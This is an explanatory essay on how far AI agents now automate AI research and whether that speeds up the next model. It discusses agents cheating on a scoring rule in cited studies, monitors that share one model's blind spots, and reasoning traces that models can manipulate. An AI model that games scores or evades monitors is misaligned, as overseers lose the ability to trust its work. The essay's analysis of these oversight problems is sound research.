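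The agents' mistakes may also be more alike than those of human researchers, because the agents share weights and training data. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). If they share the same blind spot, all five will miss it 20% of the time. A company that mistook the second situation for the first would be far too confident that its reviewers had caught the fault. Bowkis and colleagues concede in a blog version of the paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that human alignment research also contains undetected errors, so the question is which errors are worse.

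In the August study, an automated monitor scanned the logs of all 1,601 attempts, and Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. No laboratory could check its human staff this thoroughly. However, the agents, the monitors that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If that model tends to overlook a particular trick, it may overlook it in every role, so the true figure could be higher. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

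Logs help only if people can understand them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, examined three automated research projects and reports that each run left a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, which often misled the researchers who read them. The reasoning that agents write out is also becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has written that advanced models can manipulate this text and sometimes complete complex tasks without producing any. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes him saying that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki still sees the need to build defences as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, though he also hopes companies will slow down. He is counting on AI to improve oversight, but he doesn't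 think it has improved it enough yet.

### What programmers learned from compilers

Programmers once wrote much of their software in assembly language, which spells out each step for the processor. A compiler lets them write in a more readable language and translates the result into machine instructions. Most programmers now never read those instructions, and few would say they have lost control of their software. Chan and colleagues use this as an analogy for how automation might help, since higher-level languages let developers write more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. On this view, a coding agent adds another layer, and engineers will write requests in English and stop reading the code, just as their predecessors stopped reading assembly.

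People can control a system without reading every layer of it, as the comparison with compilers shows. Chan and colleagues note that compilers have occasional bugs, some of them subtle, and that programmers rely on them anyway. In one respect, agents are easier to oversee than compilers, because they usually write in languages that people can read.

But programmers can trust a compiler because the language has a specification that defines what each statement means. A correct compiler turns the rule about digits, in the filter that removed the pages about drug doses, into instructions that do exactly what the rule says. If the instructions do anything else, engineers can independently agree that the compiler has a bug.

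The coding agent was asked only to stop price lists getting through, so it had to decide for itself what counted as a price list. The software that compiled or ran its rule could have worked perfectly and still not saved a single page. Anthropic writes that people can now give Claude a goal without supplying the method. People using a compiler have to supply the method too, in the form of source code.

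A compiler is also far more predictable than an AI agent. A programmer can keep the source code, change one line and predict fairly well how the program will change. An agent that receives the same request twice may write two different programs, so the request isn't a reliable record of what the software does, and somebody still has to keep the code and be able to understand it.

Engineers can make an agent's job more like a compiler's by stating exactly what counts as success. In one Anthropic test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model, and the new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. But an exact rule helps only if it captures what people want. The scoring rule in the April study was exact, and agents used it to extract the answers. A compiler doesn't search for gaps between the rule and what people want, because it isn't optimizing a score.

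The analogy is therefore most convincing for work where someone can specify in advance what a correct result looks like and check it afterwards. Making a training program run faster is often this kind of work, but deciding which web pages a model should learn from is not. An engineer who stops reading the code that selects those pages can't count on the safety that compilers gave earlier programmers.

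## How much of the code and the research AI now does

An engineer who doesn't review one agent's code takes a small risk, but the risk grows with the amount of code agents write, and at some leading AI companies they now write most of it. It is harder to establish how much of the other work on a new model they do, because almost all the evidence comes from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public information on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Benchmarks test what a model can do, but Chan and colleagues point out that this may not reflect how much work people have automated.

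The companies also measure different things. Anthropic has published AI's share of lines of code and of research work, Google has published AI's share of new code, and OpenAI has published how many hours its agents run.

### Lines of code

By Anthropic's count, more than 80% of the lines that went into its production code in May 2026 could be traced to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. In its August risk report, Anthropic gave no exact number but attributed a "large majority" of merged production code to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

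Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code, but the company's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the lower figure in its headline, and The Decoder used the higher one. Anthropic explains the difference in a footnote to its post. The 90% estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged into production. Anthropic also considers the lower figure conservative because its tracing system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines it can't trace to Claude include files generated automatically by other software rather than written by people.

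Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code and the attribution system traces 820 of them to Claude. Of the other 180, Claude wrote 40 that the system missed, other software generated 60, and people wrote 80. Claude's share could correctly be reported as 82% (the lines traced to it), 86% (all the lines it wrote), or 91% (860 of the 940 lines written by either Claude or a person).

The lower figure leaves out experimental scripts, which probably matter more to AI research than much of the code it includes. A script that compares two ways of training a model may never enter production code, even if the company uses the result to decide how to train its next model.

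People were arguing about the 90% claim well before Anthropic published its count. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, examined the claim in October 2025, measuring AI's share of the code that engineers commit to shared codebases. Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. One reader replied that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they commit. If AI wrote 90% of the committed code, the reader expected productivity to rise at least fourfold, unless the quality of that code had dropped a lot.

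Part of this disagreement disappears once throwaway scripts are distinguished from merged code, since an engineer can generate many scripts without lowering the standard of the shared codebase. The 90% figure also appears to have been too high for merged code in October 2025, because Anthropic claimed only "more than 80%" seven months later.

The amount of code has grown along with Claude's share of it. Anthropic's engineers merged about the same number of lines per person per day from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity, not quality.

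The drop in people's share of the code, from nearly all of it to less than a fifth, doesn't prove that they write much less code than they used to, because the total has grown. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those, the other 160 would still be more than she merged before. The actual number left over is smaller, because Claude's share is above 80% and software generated some of the rest. Some people clearly do write much less, including one Anthropic employee who said in May that they hadn't written any code for about five months.

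Claude's share of the code can also rise because it does work, some of it useful, that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, it shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

An eightfold increase in merged lines may also mean that engineers do less thinking per line. METR researcher Thomas Kwa, whose colleagues don't all share his assumptions, has applied a bottleneck argument like Amdahl's law to the line count. If engineers used to spend half their time on planning, discussion and testing, and every change still needs as much of that work as before, they could only double their output even if coding took no time. To reach eight times as much, they must also have sped up that other work or be doing less of it for each line they merge. The line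 count can't show which, though doing less of it would be worse for oversight.

Google has reported a similar rise in AI-written code, from about 25% of new code in 2024 to 50% and then 75%. Much of Google's code runs products such as search, maps and phones, so these percentages are even weaker evidence about AI research than Anthropic's. OpenAI's September account of its research gives no percentage for code. The company says the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

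Claude's visible share is much smaller outside Anthropic. Claude Code makes 4.5% of the public commits on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, according to The Next Web. A commit is a saved set of changes that can contain one line or thousands, so this figure isn't comparable with a share of lines of code. It also leaves out private projects and other companies' agents.

### Code, work and control

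AI's share of the code in a project can differ widely from its share of the research. In a hypothetical project, three researchers test whether a model learns better if its training text is ordered from easy to difficult. They use a coding agent, then estimate how long a skilled person would have needed for each part of the project and how much of that part the agent did.

| Part of the project | Lines merged | Lines by the agent | Hours a person would need | Hours' worth done by the agent |
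|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and planning the test | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Writing the code | 5,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 32 |
| Running the experiments | 0 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Interpreting the results | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 50 |

The agent wrote 80% of the lines of code and did 50% of the work, but it made only one of the seven decisions, or about 14%. It chose to measure difficulty by sentence length. The researchers chose the question, the size of the test model, the score that would settle the question and the number of repeats. They also decided whether to believe the result and whether to use the new order in the company's next big training run.

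Counting decisions is a poor way to measure control because some matter far more than others. For example, the agent's choice to sort text by sentence length puts chat messages and a lot of poetry at the start and legal contracts at the end, which doesn't quite match what the researchers meant by easy and difficult. They can change this if they know the agent made that choice, but otherwise its single decision may affect the result more than several of theirs.

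Now suppose the researchers are busy that week, so they let the agent interpret the results. It recommends the new order for the big training run, and they read its summary and approve. The agent's share of the work rises from 50% to 66%, but its share of the lines of code is still 80%, so a chart of AI-written code would not show that the team had handed over the judgement of whether the idea worked.

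The agent could also write all 5,000 lines, including the 1,000 that the researchers had written themselves, while the researchers set exact requirements and checked the results by hand. The share of AI-written code would rise to 100%, but the researchers might have as much control as before.

### Anthropic's index of research work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure the work AI does, not just the lines of code it writes. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to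 5.

Claude "leads" a task at level 4 of this scale, where it does most of the work and a person supervises. Someone who leads a project usually also helps choose it and decide when it is finished, but Claude can "lead" a task without doing either. Campbell (2026) was therefore right to put the word in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

One incident that Anthropic describes seems to fit the definition. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little written context. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect such work to take two to three days. Claude chose the method, but the engineer had already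 decided that the crashes were the problem to solve.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Globaia, a website that compiles data on AI progress, lists Anthropic's later figures as 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. In August 2025, AI was only an assistant in most of the work. By August 2026, it was at least a collaborator (level 3 or higher) in more than 90% of the work. Claude led 26% (level 4) and nothing had reached level 5, so at least 64% of the work was at level 3.

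Anthropic used its own model to rate Claude's work, and the model may be too generous or too strict. Anthropic therefore compared the model's ratings with those of staff. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. The model's ratings thus appear to be at least as close to a staff member's as a colleague's would be, but the staff also work for Anthropic and could have the same blind spots.

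An error of one level can still change Claude's share considerably, because so much of the work is at level 3, just below the cutoff. If a tenth of the level 3 work really belonged at level 4, Claude's share would be about 32% instead of 26%. If a quarter of the level 4 work belonged at level 3, the share would be under 20%. Errors in both directions might cancel out, but the low agreement between staff members suggests that they don't have a firm idea of where collaborating ends and leading begins.

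The upward trend is more reliable than any single month's figure. A model that always rates Claude too highly would inflate every figure, so that bias alone couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. A change in what staff write down might explain some of the rise, for example if they now give agents written instructions for jobs they used to do themselves without telling anyone.

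The method also favours work that leaves a record. Two researchers who decide over lunch to abandon a bad idea may save the company a month of computing without leaving any trace in Slack or the project documents. Narayanan says this kind of work is hard to write down.

Epoch AI's own estimates of how AI researchers usually work at leading companies show a similar division. According to Globaia, Epoch thinks AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. It rates choosing what to work on, allocating compute and deciding which models to release at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide. Epoch describes these ratings as best guesses to start a discussion, so they support Anthropic's picture only weakly.

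### OpenAI's hours, tasks and interventions

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the people's working time. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, half of the researchers used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

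OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures effort by how long agents run, and much of that time can be wasted. The figure is therefore not necessarily equivalent to three additional researchers, although Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. A researcher might start four agents on the same bug, let each run for two hours and keep the best fix. This would count as a full agent-workday, even if she could have found the fix herself in a morning. An agent can also finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day, in which case the figure understates its contribution. The figure covers most but not all use of OpenAI's agents, and its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

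OpenAI has also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's categories of research work. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the output.

This breakdown counts tokens, so it understates the role of planning. If an agent wrote thousands of lines of code for ten experiments and then recommended which to scale up, the recommendation might add only a sentence's worth of tokens, although it might matter more than all the code. The small share for planning is therefore weak evidence that agents have little influence on plans. OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities is more direct evidence, but it relies on the company's own account.

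OpenAI researchers seem to be asking AI agents for help they once got from colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that has taken up those questions. This evidence doesn't rely on an AI model to classify anything, and researchers would presumably go back to their colleagues if the agents kept giving them bad answers.

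Agents still need guidance on longer tasks. People stepped in on over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, but that share is a rough measure of how much guidance agents need. It counts small corrections and complete changes of direction alike. It also covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks where people stepped in and the agent failed anyway. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results, estimated how long a person would have taken, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

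Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is much higher than OpenAI's result, even though Anthropic defines success more strictly. Another Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. If a researcher corrects an agent once and then gets a good result, OpenAI can count a success where Anthropic would count a failure. At both companies, people choose which tasks to give to AI, and they probably keep for themselves some of those it is least likely to complete.

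### How long a task AI can finish alone

METR measures what agents can do, whether or not companies use them that way. It hires programmers and times them on a set of software tasks, as Understanding AI explains. One task, to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. METR then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a person needs, and the agent's own running time may differ. By April 2026 the longest estimate was about 17 hours, and the length had doubled roughly every 129 days since 2023, according to Globaia. METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because its set contains too few long tasks. A 50% success rate is also far too low for work that nobody checks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this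 older model's limit was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. The tasks also have clear instructions and a result that METR can score, so they leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as deciding what to try.

### Outside checks in autumn 2026

Companies produced nearly all of these figures about themselves. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern "according to its own metrics". Companies have reasons to exaggerate automation, because it impresses investors, and reasons to understate it, because it worries regulators and the public. We therefore can't infer from their incentives whether the figures are too high or too low.

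METR has been able to compare some of Anthropic's claims with internal data. Its May review (METR, 2026) found that a company survey on how staff used Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their own work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

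The index places most of the work at the level of collaboration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) similarly found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR relied partly on what the same staff told it. The researchers also spoke of "signs of life" in autonomous work, and METR expects such work to play a larger role soon.

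METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates" how much development was speeding up. Outsiders who read only that report would therefore have underestimated the change.

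Anthropic's redactions still prevent readers from properly checking METR's reasoning. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Anthropic's McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, ETV Bharat reported.

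## Whether AI-written code makes the next model arrive sooner

A company can hand most of its coding to AI and still wait almost as long for its next model. The AI may finish its code early, but the experiments may still have to wait for chips, or it may write code that wasn't delaying the model. How much time the AI saves matters for human control because people use the time between models to test the current one and decide what to do about it.

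Coding agents might make every model arrive a few months earlier without shortening the gaps between models. Or each model might speed up work on the next by more than the last one did, so that the gaps keep shrinking. There is decent evidence for a one-time gain, though most of it comes from AI companies. Whether the gaps can keep shrinking depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

### From faster coding to faster development

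Amdahl's law, which Anthropic uses to explain its review bottleneck, also gives a formula for what a company gains from faster coding. If a step takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a model takes ten months to develop and three of those are spent writing code, agents that make the coding eight times faster would cut the three months to about eleven days. The other seven months would not change, so the model would be ready after about 7.4 months, a speed-up of 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/8), or about 1.36. Even instant coding would raise the speed-up only to 1.43. If agents could instead do 80% of the work ten times faster, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, and the model would be ready in under three months.

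In the first case, coding now takes up only about 5% of the time, so a better coding agent would hardly help. Agents would have to take over much of the planning, running and interpreting of experiments to come close to the second case. An employee quoted by Anthropic says people currently come up with the ideas and models test them about ten times faster than before. Anthropic adds that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, so the bottleneck has moved to a part of the work that hasn't sped up.

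The formula treats the steps as sequential. In practice, engineers write new code while earlier experiments run, so writing it faster saves less time than the formula predicts. The formula also treats the size of the job as fixed. A company that saves two and a half months can release the model early, or it can run more experiments and release a better model on the original date, which also counts as faster progress.

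### Tests, trials and polls

The largest speed-up comes from the test that Anthropic repeats with every release, in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Karpathy had already tuned Nanochat himself before his agent worked on it, and the agent cut the training time by only about a fifth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why some gains of this kind run out. Code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become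 at most twice as fast, however good the agent is.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. It notes that several prominent researchers think AI is so far picking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a company could make impressive gains in its first months with a new agent and far smaller ones afterwards, until a better agent could find the harder improvements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies' own tests show that recent models generally beat people who get 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

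Faster experiments help less if researchers choose the wrong ones. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, the best model's win rate rose from 51% to 64% in cases where the researcher had taken a detour, but models won only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well. There were so few cases that chance could shift either the 51% or the 64% by about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

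Those results also give a rough estimate of when letting the model choose every step would be an improvement. If researchers took detours at a share *q* of all moments, the judge would prefer the model's choice in 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of cases. This exceeds one half only if *q* is above about two thirds, and Anthropic's researchers presumably don't take detours that often. The model could still save time as an adviser, provided the researcher can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

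Programmers have misjudged how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite the trial as an influential negative result, but the tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown itself has little bearing on today's agents. The mistaken belief is more worrying, because much of the later evidence is self-reported. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, people put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues find such figures hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear.

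There is also far more code than before, but no obvious matching improvement in software. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for roughly 14 billion in 2026. Narayanan observes that software companies release only somewhat faster, which suggests that a fourteenfold increase in code can bring users only a small improvement in software.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate than the workers in METR's survey. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The poll was informal and run on Slack, so the staff most enthusiastic about AI may have been the most likely to answer. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

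Even if staff were right that AI made them four times as productive, Anthropic's models wouldn't arrive four times sooner, because researchers still need chips to test whether their ideas work at a large scale. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, Anthropic estimated that AI was making overall progress less than twice as fast. It thought that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one staff reported.

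This estimate implies a surprisingly weak link between productivity and progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a 40-fold rise in output doubles it, then

40^*e* = 2, so *e* ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

A year's progress would then take a little over nine months. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt started from the same fourfold gain and estimated that progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about seven months. On his estimate, a productivity gain of less than sixfold would be enough to double the pace. The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much limited compute slows research, so a more careful poll wouldn't resolve the difference.

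OpenAI counted experiments instead of asking staff for an estimate. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes its available compute also grew significantly. Doubling a company's chips could by itself let everyone run twice as many experiments. Agents may also make experiments so easy to run that researchers try ideas they would once have dropped. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

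OpenAI's spending is better evidence that its researchers find agents useful. The company said in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to suggest that AI has become dramatically more valuable for research, since the company could have used those chips for experiments. They also think the share is probably still low compared with company spending on staff and experiments, which is possible if it started out tiny.

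### When one gain produces the next

A company's AI research keeps speeding up only if the help from each better model outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether the help would outweigh the difficulty if AI systems did all the research and the amount of hardware stayed the same.

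Eth and Davidson start from the history of efficiency, meaning how much computing power developers need for a given result. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training stage, and they settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running models. They then compare this progress with the growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy. Software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which in their model means that fully automated research would accelerate. The evidence is weaker for algorithms in general, because close to half of the algorithm families in a wider study had hardly become more efficient in decades.

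Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to research that people and AI do together. They call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In their main version, this happens if

[ε(Ȧ,R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here *A* is software efficiency, *Ȧ* is the rate at which it improves, *R* is research effort and *C* is the capability of the models. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in the brackets rises when the second rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. The bracketed fraction is the return to research, which is how much software improves for a given growth in effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The next term is how much research effort a more capable model adds, and the last is how much more capable the models get when the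 software becomes more efficient.

The return to research is the same ratio *r* that Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated at between 1.2 and 1.9. They could leave out the other two terms because they assumed AI did all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency also doubled the research effort. While people still do part of the work, doubling efficiency less than doubles research effort, and the product of the three terms can be below 1 even if *r* is above 1.

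In a simple case, a company doubles the efficiency of its software in 12 months, but ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling would take 24 months with the same research effort. Whether the second doubling takes less time than the first depends on how much research effort the better model adds.

| Each doubling multiplies research effort by | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
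| 2.5 | 12 months | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

With a multiplier of 2.5, the left side of the condition is about 1.3, and each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If nothing changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, though something would obviously run out first. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. With a multiplier of 1.5, the left side is about 0.6 and progress gradually slows. AI still helps a lot in that case, because the second doubling takes 16 months instead of the 24 it would take without AI. A company can therefore be well below the threshold and still get its next model sooner because of AI.

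Cunningham and colleagues assessed the current state of AI development using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They took the return to research as 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. On the scale they used, the response of capability to efficiency was about 6.5. Research effort would then have to rise by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for each extra point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

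Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time and took the later fourfold estimate at face value. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point, well short of 15%. To reach the threshold over the same period, researchers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive. The team concludes that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

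That conclusion depends on inputs that could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list Anson Ho's estimate that it rises tenfold. Using Ho's estimate and changing nothing else, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the original threshold.

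Other errors would push the result the opposite way. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it measures only what staff can produce, while research effort also includes the chips used for experiments. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the team's members call the calibration "very loose". They see several reasons an acceleration might fade but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

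AI might also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results take few resources to check, as when an agent makes a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where checking takes many, as in designing a new architecture. If two processes each use 50 of the 100 units of compute in a training run, and AI cuts one process's use by 90%, the total falls to 55 units. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total couldn't fall below 50 until the company improved the other one. To outsiders, the early part of such a temporary speedup could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

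Forecasters polled by METR in August 2025 thought a large speed-up was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (the amount of compute combined with software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. They answered before most of the automation that companies have since reported.

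### The dispute over compute

A researcher can think of an idea in a minute but may need thousands of chips for a week to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments. If agents propose ten times as many experiments and the company gets no additional chips, most of the new experiments will have to wait.

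Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, work out what this could mean for the threshold. They assume that research effort depends on both experimental compute and labour, with compute counting for about two thirds:

effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

Doubling the labour then raises research effort by only 26%, and ten times the labour gives just over twice the effort. On these figures, the return from adding automated researchers falls to about a third of what it would otherwise be, which puts it below 1. Adding many AI researchers would therefore speed up the company's research, but the speed-up wouldn't sustain itself.

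Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute would slow progress, but they don't think it would necessarily prevent an acceleration. Historically, the advances that improved models have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If an experiment needs half as much compute as before, a company can run twice as many on the chips it already has. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden model how far such an acceleration could go, allowing for a limit on software efficiency and for diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel.

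The reply works best if researchers can learn what they need from small, cheap experiments. There is some evidence that often they can't. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that past improvements in algorithms have mostly paid off at large scales. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is the compute used for training. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. Doubling both raises it to 400. Under this formula, agents could make one discovery after another and the company would still have to wait for more chips to benefit.

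Nobody knows how close reality comes to the extreme case. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute from how companies responded to price changes, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gets a team almost as far as doubling both, compute isn't much of a limit.

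In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, for security reasons. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if compute were scarce. However, this doesn't show how much more research OpenAI could do with extra chips.

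Better models also help companies earn or raise money to buy more compute, which they can use to develop still better models. This loop runs more slowly than the software loop because it requires building data centres, which some people don't want nearby. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 such projects in the United States were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. A shortage of chips therefore won't stop AI research from speeding up, but it could keep it from speeding up as quickly as the software loop alone would allow.

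### Whether Anthropic's accounts conflict

By some measures, models are already improving faster. Anthropic says that the length of the tasks they can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double about every seven. AI-written code could have contributed to this, but so could more compute, better data and ideas from people, and the faster trend alone doesn't show which of them did.

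A jump in capability can be misleading evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, its models had been gaining about 15 or 16 points a year. With Mythos Preview, the rate rose to 1.9 to 4.3 times that, depending on which earlier model Anthropic counted from. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains and attributed those it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend.

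Anthropic couldn't publish the details of the advance, so outsiders can't check its explanation. The size of the jump is also uncertain. Naam used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to the public version of the index and got a less impressive result, although at least one of his converted scores doesn't match the published number.

Anthropic gave a more direct estimate in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe the pace was double what it would be without AI. It was less confident about this than before because its most concrete tests had started to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models. Anthropic's September system card likewise found no sustained doubling of the pace.

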